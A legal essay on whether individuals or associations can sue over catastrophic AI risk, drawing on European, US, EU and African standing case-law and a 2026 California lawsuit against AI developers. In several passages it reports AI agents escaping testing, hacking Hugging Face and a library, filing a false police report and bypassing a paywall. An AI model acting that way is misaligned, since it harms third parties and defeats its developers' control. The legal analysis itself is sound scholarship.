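In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v Switzerland* (1997), the applicants lived within about five kilometres of the Mühleberg nuclear power station, in the zone where an accident would be most dangerous. When the operator asked to extend its licence and increase production, the residents objected that the plant had serious defects. The government dismissed their objections, and Swiss law did not let them challenge the decision in court. They complained in Strasbourg under Article 6, which gives people access to a court when a dispute concerns their civil rights.

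The European Court of Human Rights accepted the residents near the nuclear plant as victims because the Swiss government had itself considered their objections. But it ruled, by 12 votes to 8, that Article 6 did not apply. Article 6 required that the licence directly affect their right to physical safety, and the Court held that they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent". Seven of the dissenting judges asked whether people had to be irradiated before they could go to court.

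The neighbours of another Swiss reactor, Beznau II, submitted an expert report about its defects but also lost. In *Athanassoglou and Others v Switzerland* (2000), the Court held by 12 votes to 5 that Article 6 did not apply, because the link between the licence and their safety was too remote. It thought they were really objecting to nuclear power itself. The Court said that whether to use nuclear power is a policy decision for each state to make democratically.

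Neither judgment concerns the right to life, so they do not decide whether a neighbour can bring a complaint under Article 2. The Court has also become less rigid since then, saying in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that in climate change cases judges must consider how severe and irreversible the harm might be when they apply the requirement of imminent danger. But a government defending a data centre would still cite both Swiss cases, especially *Athanassoglou* if the neighbour's real objection was to AI.

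Officials had drawn a zone around the Swiss applicants' homes, as they had in Campania. The zone helped the Italian applicants' case because waste was already burning there, but it did not help the Swiss, who feared an accident that had not happened. Someone who lives near a data centre and breathes its turbine exhaust is in the same position as the Italians, while a neighbour who fears a missile is in the same position as the Swiss. That changes if the authorities have information about a planned attack, because the *Osman* duty could then apply.

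Without such information, she would do better to ask for an emergency plan, a warning system, or an explanation of why the state approved the site so close to homes. The duty to inform people about dangerous activities nearby gives these requests some support. She would find it harder to force the company to move its computers to a desert, where it would still run the same models.

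## Associations that campaign on AI safety

An association can sometimes bring a case that none of its members could bring alone. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the individual complaints of four elderly women, but it heard the association they belonged to and found that Switzerland had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. If the Court treated an AI safety group in the same way, the group would not have to prove that any of its members was in more danger than everyone else.

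So far the Court has given associations this right only in climate cases. A group that campaigns on AI would have to show that it is the kind of association the Court accepts, and that catastrophic AI risk is similar enough to climate change to justify the same treatment.

### What the Court required of the Swiss association

Association standing is the right of an organisation to bring a claim on behalf of affected people without being a victim itself. The Court set three conditions, which Weber quotes in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024):

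- The association must exist lawfully in the country concerned, or have standing to act there.
- It must pursue a dedicated purpose, in line with its statutes, of defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people in that country. Action against climate threats can be all of that purpose or only part of it.
- It must be "genuinely qualified and representative" to act for people whose lives, health or well-being face specific threats from climate change.

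The Court could hear an association even if none of its members met the victim test for individuals. The Court also considers the association's membership, whether it is non-profit, how transparently its leaders govern it, and whether hearing it would serve the proper administration of justice.

The Swiss association met these conditions even though campaigners had designed it for litigation. According to Weber, Greenpeace Switzerland started the case after the Dutch group Urgenda won a climate judgment against its government, and the association's statutes included legal action among its aims.

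The association won under Article 8, the right to private and family life. The Court did not decide whether it could also rely on Article 2, so an AI safety group should invoke both. Article 8 may even be easier to rely on, because the Court held that it includes a right to effective protection from the serious adverse effects of climate change on people's lives and health.

The association also won under Article 6, because the Swiss courts had not given it proper access to a judge. Article 6 covered its complaint that Switzerland was not carrying out climate measures already in Swiss law, but not its demands for new policy. An AI group would therefore have a better claim to a hearing in its national courts if it asked the government to enforce existing AI rules rather than adopt new ones.

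In *Greenpeace Nordic v Norway* (October 2025), the Court again refused to treat the individual applicants as victims but confirmed that the organisations could bring the case. The dispute was about how Norway assesses the environmental impact of exploring for oil and gas, and Norway won on the substance.

### How closely AI resembles climate change

The Court let associations bring climate cases mainly because climate change is "a common concern of humankind" and because present and future generations must share the burden of dealing with it. Other parts of the judgment rely on the state of the science, the targets governments have agreed, the danger of irreversible harm, and the difficulty people have in challenging complex policies on their own.

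Compared with climate change, AI risk falls furthest short on scientific agreement. The Court relied on a climate panel whose summaries governments approve line by line. The nearest counterpart for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which has an international panel of expert advisers. It records wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems.

Some narrower facts are better supported. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged the incident, Hugging Face published its own findings, and outside researchers investigated parts of it (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). An association could ask a court to accept that AI agents already act against their developers' intentions, but it could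 not yet show comparable agreement that such behaviour will lead to a catastrophe.

The lack of agreed targets for AI safety is almost as serious a problem. Governments have agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the Court derived a timetable from these commitments and climate science. Each state must in principle reach net-zero emissions within about three decades, set intermediate targets, and quantify how much it can still emit. The judges could find gaps in Switzerland's plans by comparing them with these requirements.

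No government has promised to keep AI below a particular level of capability. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires states to manage risks but sets no such limit. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on superintelligence on 29 September 2026. However, EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the accord has no mandatory timeline or sanctions.

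A court could avoid inventing a limit by reviewing how the government reached its decisions. Weber explains that the Court also requires states to base climate policy on appropriate scientific evidence and make that evidence public. It could apply the same requirements to a state's AI policy without deciding how capable a model may be.

The argument about future generations fits AI less well than climate change. With climate change, the concern is that today's governments will postpone emissions cuts and leave the consequences to people who cannot yet vote. If an AI catastrophe is only a few years away, as some researchers fear, most of the people in danger are alive now and many can vote. Extinction would also leave no later generation to bear the consequences, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong people who will never exist.

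A loss of control that people survived would fit the Court's reasoning better. The nonprofits suing in California warn of a permanent loss of control, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). People born afterwards would have to live with it even though they had no say in the decisions that caused it.

The argument from irreversibility is at least as strong for AI as for climate change. Nobody could undo extinction or reliably recall a system that had copied itself across the internet. Judge Pavli, writing in Verfassungsblog, compares the point at which climate inaction can no longer be repaired to a black hole's event horizon. Climate scientists can estimate which temperatures are dangerous, but nobody knows which AI system would be the first that people could not control. A government could therefore argue that there is no threshold to enforce,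 while a campaigner could argue that the government should not wait because the threshold is unknown.

People need associations to challenge AI policy for much the same reasons they need them to challenge climate policy. In an earlier case about Spanish villagers who opposed a dam, the Court observed that associations are sometimes people's only means of defending their interests against complex administrative decisions. Someone challenging a government's AI policy would need experts in machine learning, security and perhaps virology, as well as lawyers.

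Such a case would be expensive. The Swiss association claimed costs of about €715,000, and the Court awarded it €80,000. Weber cites research finding that the litigation was possible only with Greenpeace's money.

Climate change and catastrophic AI risk are less alike in their causes. Greenhouse gases come from countless sources in every country, so the Court relaxed its usual approach to causation. A handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, and a government could argue that the Court's ordinary rules on dangerous activities are enough when everyone knows who is creating the danger. But associations have standing because the victims are hard to single out, and that is true of AI even if few companies develop it.

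A case about AI is weakest on the science and the targets, which matter more to whether a state has done enough than to whether an association may speak for people who are all in the same danger. The Court might therefore agree to hear an AI safety association but have no accepted standard for judging the government.

### Does the exception stop at climate change?

The objection to this approach is that the Court meant to make an exception only for climate change. Weber leaves open whether association standing extends beyond climate change. She suggests that biodiversity loss or ocean acidification could also threaten human rights, though less obviously.

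The Court's reasoning fits AI less well than either of those examples. The judges drew their conditions partly from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives environmental groups rights to get information, take part in decisions and go to court. The treaty could help a group oppose a data centre's gas turbines, but it does not cover the dangers of the AI models running there.

Some critics think the Court went too far even for climate change. Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented from most of the judgment, thought the majority had gone beyond what the victim requirement in Article 34 allows. Weber replies that the Court interprets the Convention as a living document and has long given "victim" more than one meaning. His argument supports the Court's power to create new exceptions but doesn't show that it should create one for AI.

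The Court refused to hear the five local associations in *Cannavacciuolo* less than ten months after *KlimaSeniorinnen*, which is good evidence that the exception is narrow. However, the associations' members could apply as individuals, and many residents did so successfully. People who fear that humans will lose control of AI could not do the same if the Court requires each applicant to stand out from the rest of the population.

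Pavli defends the association route by observing that legal systems often create collective remedies for diffuse harm, such as class actions that let a group challenge the combined effect of a policy. These remedies have become increasingly common in competition law, consumer protection, data protection and environmental law. His argument could apply beyond climate change, because a risk that threatens a whole population is about as diffuse as a risk can be.

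Pavli's examples only partly support an AI group's case. Legislatures created many of the remedies he cites, and the people in a class action have usually suffered at least some harm already. He also calls climate change a "unique challenge" that needs unusual solutions, which a government would quote against an AI group. His article expresses one judge's opinion and is not a ruling.

An AI safety group could make better use of his suggestion that individual and association standing compensate for each other. In his view, the Court may set a very high bar for individuals as long as other routes to a remedy remain open. If a government asked the Court to apply the strict climate test for individuals to AI, the group could reply that the Court should then also apply the part of *KlimaSeniorinnen* that gives associations standing.

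That reply is persuasive, but a government could avoid it by relying on the Court's older case-law on future violations, under which most people worried about AI would also fail to qualify as victims.

An AI group would also have to try the national courts before going to the European Court of Human Rights, and many national courts may not recognise its standing. Pavli wants national systems to copy the European Court's rules for climate associations, because otherwise that court would have to act as a court of first instance on complicated questions of fact, science and policy. That would be at least as difficult with AI, where private companies hold much of the evidence.

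### Would existing groups qualify?

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, is a Dutch foundation, so it would satisfy the condition of lawful existence in a case against the Netherlands. Dutch foundations have no members, but this need not rule out a claim, because the Court also allows associations to act for "other affected individuals". Urgenda is also a foundation, and the Dutch courts heard its climate case.

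PauseAI would have more trouble showing that it represents people in the Netherlands. The Swiss association had more than 2,000 members, all women from the age group most at risk in heatwaves. PauseAI has volunteers and supporters, but they don't belong to a comparable group, because the risk is to everyone. It would also need to show that it exists to defend people's rights and not just to change technology policy. It would help if its statutes referred to the lives and health of people in the Netherlands.

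Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs in California, has members and long experience of litigation. Its website, which carries *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), describes suing on behalf of its members and lists campaigns on drug prices, health care, trade and climate. This breadth is not necessarily a problem, because the Court allows the relevant purpose to be one of several. But Public Citizen is American and works mainly on American policy, so it could hardly claim to represent the people of a European state.

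The Alliance for Secure AI, another of the Californian plaintiffs, has a much narrower focus. It is the trading name of an American non-profit corporation, Future Tech Insights Inc., so it would face the same jurisdictional problem in Europe. Its specialism would help show that it is qualified to speak about AI, but would not by itself show that it represents the people exposed to the danger.

Campaigners who want to bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights would probably do best to found a new association in the country they mean to sue. They could recruit residents as members and state in its statutes that it aims to protect those residents' lives. The Court did not object when Greenpeace helped to found such an association in Switzerland.

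### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, The Alliance for Secure AI, Irreplaceable Education Fund and Heat Initiative asked a California state court to freeze the development of the most advanced AI. They are suing companies under a law on business practices. The case is instructive because the plaintiffs had to identify how a danger to everyone had already harmed them in particular. However, a victory would not establish that any government had failed to protect life, or that anyone was a victim under the European Convention.

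In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Irreplaceable Education Fund and others name seven defendants: Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities. The plaintiffs begin with incidents that have already happened. Besides the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach in Australia, they allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and bypassed a paywall to get vote-count data from the state of Georgia. They then cite the companies' own warnings of catastrophe.

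California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs object to five practices:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them
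- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Hacking is the easiest of these to call unlawful because breaking into a computer is already a crime, but the plaintiffs must still show that a company is legally responsible for something its agent did without instructions. No statute forbids a company from developing superintelligence.

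The plaintiffs also rely on public nuisance, a legal doctrine about conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. According to ABC News, they say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their computer systems. The nuisance claim covers both past incidents and future harm, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

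A private person who sues directly over a public nuisance in California must show that it was "specially injurious" to them. This is close to requiring that they be more exposed than other people, and a plaintiff who feared extinction would probably fail to show that. Here the nonprofits use nuisance as an example of an unlawful business practice, so they may need to satisfy only the standing rule in the Unfair Competition Law. The companies are likely to argue that this evades the older special-injury requirement.

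EconoTimes reports that the plaintiffs want an order to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable ones on the day of the complaint. The order would also stop them from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

Such an order would be hard to enforce, because a new model may be better than an old one at mathematics and worse at following instructions. The judge would have to decide whether it was more capable overall. The order would also leave every other developer free to continue, an objection the Hawaii court raised to Hunt's lawsuit. The second part is more precise, since it concerns who or what directs the research, but a company could dispute how much human supervision makes research no longer autonomous.

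Hetzscholdt finds the plaintiffs' evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks the order they want is much harder to justify. He points out that they tend to treat incomplete understanding of AI systems as if it meant nobody could control them. Engineers and doctors cannot predict with certainty how aircraft and medicines will behave either, but they manage the risks by testing and monitoring. This comparison works best for risks that become visible in small failures, and is less reassuring about a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

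The European Court of Human Rights would be even less likely to order a freeze. Pavli reports that in *Fliegenschnee*, a recent Austrian case, the court held that the Convention gives nobody a right to a particular climate measure, such as a ban on selling fossil fuels. An AI association whose case reached the court could ask for an adequate system of regulation, but the state would choose what the system included.

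### Suing over money instead of death

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the practice they challenge. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers from each company's models, according to ABC News.

An association that sues over money it has already spent relies on a financial injury of its own that has already happened. It does not have to prove that an AI catastrophe is imminent or that it threatens the association more than anyone else. Most people who sued over future disasters lost because they could not prove such things.

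The argument rests on *California Medical Association v. Aetna Healthcare of California Inc* (2023). A doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy of discouraging doctors from referring patients to out-of-network providers. The association's staff spent time investigating the policy and advising doctors about it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation has standing if it incurs costs responding to a perceived unfair practice that threatens its existing mission. The costs of the lawsuit do not count. The Chamber, a business lobby, had urged the court to limit standing to plaintiffs who had business dealings with the defendant.

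Suppose a children's charity set aside $50,000 for a campaign against online bullying but instead spent it on teaching schools how to respond to dangerous chatbots. Under the Californian rule, that spending could give the charity standing if the chatbots threatened the work it already did. If it spent the money on lawyers to prepare a case against the chatbots' developer, it would have no standing.

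This rule may favour general campaigners over specialists. Irreplaceable Education Fund says it shifted resources from other work to AI risks, which is the kind of loss the court recognised in *Aetna*. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI, so a company could argue that the Alliance's spending on AI was part of its normal work. The Alliance might answer that it had to abandon some AI projects to deal with more urgent ones.

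Public Citizen is somewhere in between. In August and September 2025, it published a model state law on AI in health insurance and joined a coalition that opposed the federal government's use of Grok. This record shows that AI was part of its mission before the lawsuit, but makes it harder to argue that the defendants diverted it from other work.

Each plaintiff must also connect its costs to the defendants' conduct. A group that spent money responding to the Hugging Face attack can trace that spending to OpenAI fairly easily, but less easily to Meta. If a group spent money on general education about superintelligence, the companies could argue that it was reacting to a public debate and not to anything a particular company had done.

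In a federal court, the plaintiffs would probably lose on this point. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors' groups opposed to abortion challenged the US government's decision to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. They argued that they had standing because they had spent money on studies, petitions and public education in response. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a policy.

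The Supreme Court distinguished an older case in which a landlord gave false information to a housing charity's staff, which directly interfered with the charity's work advising people on where they could rent. An AI safety group might meet that narrower rule if an AI agent broke into the group's computers and disrupted its work, but the group's complaint would then be about an intrusion that had already happened.

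The two rulings are compatible because the federal one applies the US Constitution's limits on federal courts, while California decides who may use its own courts. If the companies moved the case to federal court and that court found no injury in fact, it would normally have to return the case to state court.

A good argument for the stricter federal rule is that any organisation can spend money opposing something it objects to, so counting diverted resources as an injury could give almost every campaign group a right to sue. California's conditions reduce this problem but do not remove it. Still, a claimant who fears an AI catastrophe may reasonably prefer a slightly artificial rule to one that stops her from suing until the catastrophe has happened.

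Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. The Californian court has not yet settled the question. On 13 November, Bot Mutiny reported that no court had ruled on the complaint and no defendant had filed a response. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

State governments are seeking similar orders without having to show that they lost money. Claims Journal reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in November. Eight other states sued in October and want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though it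 did not say the lawsuit was the reason.

A 2020 EU directive on collective actions gives European groups a closer counterpart to the Californian lawsuit than a complaint in Strasbourg. It lets consumer organisations approved by a member state ask a national court to stop a company from breaking certain EU laws, now including the AI Act. The organisation does not have to prove that anyone has lost money, and the directive covers breaches that "may harm" consumers as well as those that already have. The organisation would still have to identify a breach of the AI Act. If a company complied with the Act but its model was still dangerous, the organisation would have to take its complaint to the government.

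## Does a risk shared by everyone leave nobody able to sue

Campaigners resort to arguments about diverted spending because someone who simply fears extinction seems unable to sue at all. The reasoning behind that conclusion is short:

1. A person can complain about a danger only if it affects her more than it affects other people.
2. Extinction would affect everyone equally.
3. So nobody can complain about the danger of extinction before it happens.
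4. Nobody would survive to complain afterwards.
5. So the gravest danger of all never has a claimant.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most of the premises are hard to dispute. Extinction might affect a child more than a pensioner, because she would lose more years of life and is more likely to be alive if the disaster comes late. But this would hardly single her out, since every other child could say the same.

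The remaining premise is that a claimant must be in more danger than other people, and courts disagree about it. Some compare the claimant's risk with other people's, and no claimant can meet that test when the risk is extinction, because everyone faces it equally. Others consider only the size of the claimant's own risk, so a claimant doesn't have to be in more danger than anyone else.

### How large the risk to each person would be

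Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction in the next ten years, spread evenly across them. The chance of getting through all ten years is 0.9, so the chance of getting through any one of them is the tenth root of 0.9. Since everyone dies if the event occurs, each person's annual risk of death from it is:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1.05 per cent

The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety in the UK, set a limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) for activities that put members of the public at risk in the wider interest of society. It would not normally tolerate an annual risk of death from such an activity above 1 in 10,000 for those people. Below that limit, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

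| Chance of extinction in ten years | Each person's annual risk | Compared with the UK limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | about 1.05 per cent (1 in 95) | about 105 times as high |
| 1 per cent | about 0.1 per cent (1 in 1,000) | about 10 times as high |
| 0.1 per cent | about 0.01 per cent (1 in 10,000) | about equal |

Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction within a decade would therefore put every resident of the country at the limit. A 1 per cent chance would give each of them about two and a half times the annual risk of the dialysis patient in the cyberattack example, who had a 1 in 500 chance of dying over five years. Under a test of relative exposure, the patient could sue but the residents could not, although the residents would be in more danger.

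Whether a court finds that the risk exceeds the limit depends on whose estimate it believes. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record, put it at 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over 78 years, these are annual risks of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000, so the specialists' estimate is well above the British limit and the superforecasters' is below it. Both groups answered before the release of ChatGPT, so neither estimate reflects advances in AI since then.

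No court has adopted the British limit as a test of who may sue. The regulator uses it to judge whether an activity is acceptable, and wrote it for places such as chemical plants and nuclear power stations, where engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from records of how often pumps and valves fail. Still, the comparison shows that, on many serious estimates, a court could not reject the claimant's case on the ground that her own danger was trivial. To reject it, the court would have to find that she had not proved the estimate, or that too many other people shared the danger.

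### Germany and the Netherlands

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions until 2030. In the *Neubauer* case, a group of mostly young people complained that the limits were too generous. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2021) held that their complaint did not become an *actio popularis* merely because very large numbers of people were in the same position. A complainant's own rights must be at stake, but she does not generally have to be "especially affected" in a way that distinguishes her from all other persons. The court noted that EU law differs on this.

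This is essentially a choice of absolute over relative exposure, although the court did not put a figure on either.

The court also rejected the objection that a risk of future harm cannot yet violate anyone's rights. It held that a law can conflict with fundamental rights now even if the danger will emerge only as the authorities carry out the law, certainly if nobody can correct the course of events once it begins. It was enough that climate change might harm the complainants within their own lifetimes. The government could not defeat the complaint at this stage by arguing that Germany could not stop climate change alone. Even complainants living in Bangladesh and Nepal had standing.

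Someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI could use all of this reasoning. She would have to rely on her own right to life, because the court held that unborn people and future generations have no rights of this kind.

The German Federal Constitutional Court heard the *Neubauer* complaint, but the complainants had less success with the argument an AI claimant would want to make, that the state had failed to avert a catastrophic threat. The court repeated the collider decision's language about harm of "apocalyptic" proportions, but it could not find such a failure because Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and adopted climate targets.

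The complainants won on a different ground. The Act postponed so much of the necessary reduction that, after 2030, the state might have to restrict almost every kind of freedom to achieve it. That argument depends on a carbon budget, the limited amount of carbon dioxide a country can emit before warming passes an agreed level, so whatever people emit today leaves less for later. A claimant could similarly argue that if Germany lets companies build ever more capable systems now, it will need much harsher controls on computing later. But nobody can calculate how much AI development is left before the danger becomes unacceptable, and the German constitution contains a specific duty to protect the environment but no similar duty for AI.

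The Dutch Supreme Court went further in the foundation Urgenda's case over the Netherlands' emissions. According to the English translation published by Urgenda (2019), the government argued that Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention guarantee only individual rights and do not protect society as a whole. The court held instead that the state's duty covers the population of a whole region, even if the danger will materialise only decades from now or nobody can name the people it will harm. It read "immediate" in the phrase "real and immediate risk" to mean that the danger directly threatens people, not that it will strike soon.

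The Dutch judges accepted that Urgenda could not have complained to the European Court of Human Rights, because a foundation cannot be a potential victim of a threat to life. But Dutch law lets an organisation combine the similar interests of many people in one claim, so Urgenda could sue on behalf of residents "who are in fact such victims". The court upheld an order for the state to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

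The European Court of Human Rights' climate exposure test has since made it much harder to call every resident a victim. Organisations can still sue in Dutch courts, because their right to do so comes from Dutch law. In 2024 the District Court of The Hague allowed Greenpeace to sue on behalf of the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, but refused eight individual claimants, according to *Multilayered Non-Majoritarianism*, an article about European climate litigation.

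Urgenda had an advantage that an AI claimant would lack, because the Dutch government accepted the facts about climate change and the urgent need to act. It disputed mainly whether human rights law obliged it to act. A government defending its AI policy would also dispute the danger.

### The European Union's test

Under the EU treaties, a private person who thinks the AI Act is too weak can ask the EU's courts to annul it only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to her.

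The Court of Justice defined individual concern in *Plaumann* (1963), where a German clementine importer challenged a decision about the customs duty on the fruit. The court held that a decision individually concerns an applicant only if it affects the applicant because of attributes peculiar to that applicant, or circumstances that differentiate the applicant from all other persons. The company lost because anyone could start importing clementines.

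The EU's requirement of "individual concern" is stricter than requiring a relative exposure above 1. In *Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a challenge to the EU's target of cutting emissions by 40 per cent by 2030. The applicants were an association of young Sami people and 36 individuals from five EU countries, Kenya and Fiji, who worked mainly in farming and tourism. They argued that climate change affected each of them differently, through droughts, floods, heatwaves or melting snow. The court replied that climate change is likely to affect everyone in one way or another, and that differences in its effects do not amount to individual concern. By the same reasoning, the dialysis patient would probably lack standing despite a relative exposure of 1,000, because anyone's kidneys can fail.

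The *Carvalho* applicants told the court it was paradoxical that nobody could show individual concern precisely when an EU failure had far-reaching consequences. Lawyers call this version of the universality argument the Plaumann paradox. The court did not deny that its test had this effect, but answered that the treaty imposes the condition and judges cannot set it aside, even to give people effective protection. It also relied on other remedies, chiefly the power of national courts to ask it whether an EU law is valid.

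*The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation*, a 2026 article, objects that the treaty says only "individual concern" and that the comparison with all other persons is the court's own interpretation. In 2002 Advocate General Francis Jacobs, one of the court's advisers, suggested that the court instead ask whether a measure has a substantial adverse effect on the applicant's interests. That would be close to a test of absolute exposure, and the court declined to adopt it.

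The objection about the treaty's wording is convincing, but the member states share responsibility for the result. The court's interpretation of the condition was already well known when they revised the treaty in 2009, yet they relaxed the condition only for some non-legislative acts and kept it for legislation.

According to the same article, the route through national courts probably does not work for climate targets. EU law allows member states to set stricter climate measures, so a national judge seldom needs to know whether the EU target is valid. This route may be more useful for AI. According to its preamble, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act itself authorises them to. Suppose a claimant asked a national court to order stricter rules and the government replied that EU law forbade them. The judge might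 then have to ask the Court of Justice whether the Act does forbid them and, if so, whether that is compatible with the right to life. The claimant would still need standing in the national court and could not compel the judge to refer the question.

A successful challenge could also backfire, because annulling a weak law leaves no law at all. The applicants in *Carvalho* therefore asked the court to keep the existing targets in force until the legislature replaced them with stricter ones. Anyone who challenged a weak AI law would have to make a similar request.

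The test may soon become easier for associations to meet. In *Medel*, four associations representing judges challenged the EU Council's approval of Poland's recovery plan, which included conditions about the Polish justice system. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta concluded that they had standing, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-555/24 P* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *An Off-Ramp for the Plaumann Paradox* (2026) explains that she considers an association that protects a collective interest to have a distinct interest of its own. Her opinion does not bind the court, and eucrim's *Case C-555/24 P* lists no judgment.

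Commentators disagree about whether the court has already relaxed its criteria for who can sue. Burelli (2026) writes that it recently adopted more flexible criteria in *Nicoventures*, a case about flavoured heated tobacco, while *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* notes that the court did not follow its Advocate General's proposals in that case. Recognising a tobacco company's commercial interest or an association's collective interest would not help an individual whose only complaint is a risk of death she shares with everyone else.

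### What the US Supreme Court has said about shared injuries

American defendants usually rely on *Lujan v Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Environmentalists challenged a rule that exempted American projects abroad from a duty to consult experts on endangered species. Two of them had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see the animals, but the Supreme Court found no imminent injury because they had no definite plans to go. The Court added that a person who complains only that the government is not obeying the law has a generalised grievance, because every citizen has the same interest in lawful government. Even an Act of Congress cannot turn that interest alone into a right to sue in federal court.

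*Lujan* is a poor comparison for the case of a plaintiff who fears extinction, though an AI company or government agency would cite it. The environmentalists' interest in lawful government was too abstract to support a suit. A plaintiff's interest in staying alive is concrete, even though other people share it.

The Supreme Court said in *FEC v Akins* (1998) that an injury may be concrete even though many people share it, and gave the example of a mass accident. A group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat a lobbying organisation as a political committee, which would have required the organisation to publish information about its finances. Almost any voter could have made the same complaint, but the Court found an injury in fact because the voters lacked specific information that the law entitled them to.

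In *Massachusetts v EPA* (2007), the majority applied this reasoning to climate change. It said that rising seas were already taking land from Massachusetts, and that the state's interest was no smaller because other places were losing land too. Chief Justice Roberts, one of four dissenters, thought the very idea of global warming seemed inconsistent with a requirement of particularised injury, because warming harms humanity at large.

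Neither *Akins* nor *Massachusetts* would be enough to give standing to someone suing over AI risk. In both cases Congress had passed a law that allowed the challenge, and the majority in *Massachusetts* gave the plaintiff special consideration because it was a state.

The Supreme Court answered the universality argument most directly in *United States v SCRAP* (1973), in which law students challenged an increase in railway freight charges because it would discourage recycling. The Court refused to deny standing to injured people merely because many others were also injured, since otherwise "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". Courts have since treated *SCRAP* as an extreme example of how remote an injury can be and still support standing, and few lawyers would rely on its facts today. But in *Spokeo v Robins* (2016) the Supreme Court again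 said that a large number of victims does not by itself turn an injury into a generalised grievance.

These cases cast doubt on part of the ruling against Hunt in Hawaii. The judge objected that AI would affect Hunt no differently from other residents, which is a weak reason to reject a claim about a threat to life. The finding that his injuries were too speculative is much harder to answer. In American law, the obstacle for someone who fears extinction is probably the requirement that the injury be "certainly impending", which would apply even if she were the only person in danger.

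### A system that does not require a victim

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors compliance with the African Charter, accepts complaints from people and organisations that are not victims. In *SERAC v Nigeria* (2001), a Nigerian and an American organisation complained about oil pollution and military violence in Ogoniland, in the Niger Delta. The Commission found that Nigeria had violated several rights of the Ogoni people. It remarked that the Charter had "wisely" allowed the *actio popularis*, a public-interest complaint that someone other than a victim can bring.

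Under this system, the universality argument does not apply, because an AI safety group could complain on behalf of an entire population without showing that anyone in it was more exposed than anyone else.

An organisation complaining to the African Commission would have to try the national courts first, unless they were plainly useless, and it could not base its complaint exclusively on news reports. In *SERAC*, the people of Ogoniland had already suffered, so the case does not establish how the Commission would treat a feared catastrophe. The Commission can only make recommendations, and governments often ignore them. The African Court can issue binding judgments, but organisations can take a case there directly only against the handful of states that have agreed to this.

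African governments also have little power over the companies that build the most advanced models. The African system matters here mainly because it shows that a human rights body can function without a victim requirement.

### Did the drafters of the Convention intend the gap?

The claim that the European Convention excludes universal dangers by design could mean that its drafters intended to exclude them, or only that the tests judges have since developed have that effect. There is little historical evidence that the drafters intended it.

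The drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights, working in 1949 and 1950, were mainly concerned about dictatorship. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, a French politician who had fought in the Resistance, presented the plan to the Council of Europe's assembly. He warned that democracies lose their freedoms one at a time, and that somebody must be able to sound the alarm before it is too late. This suggests the drafters wanted protection to come early, but Teitgen was thinking of governments that seize power, not of dangerous technology.

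When governments drafted the European Convention on Human Rights, they argued mostly about whether individuals should be able to complain at all. Some, including the British, feared a flood of frivolous or politically motivated petitions. Under the compromise, individuals could petition only against a state that had agreed to accept such petitions, and they had to claim to be "the victim" of a violation. Since 1998 all member states have had to accept individual petitions, but Article 34 still requires the applicant to claim to be "the victim".

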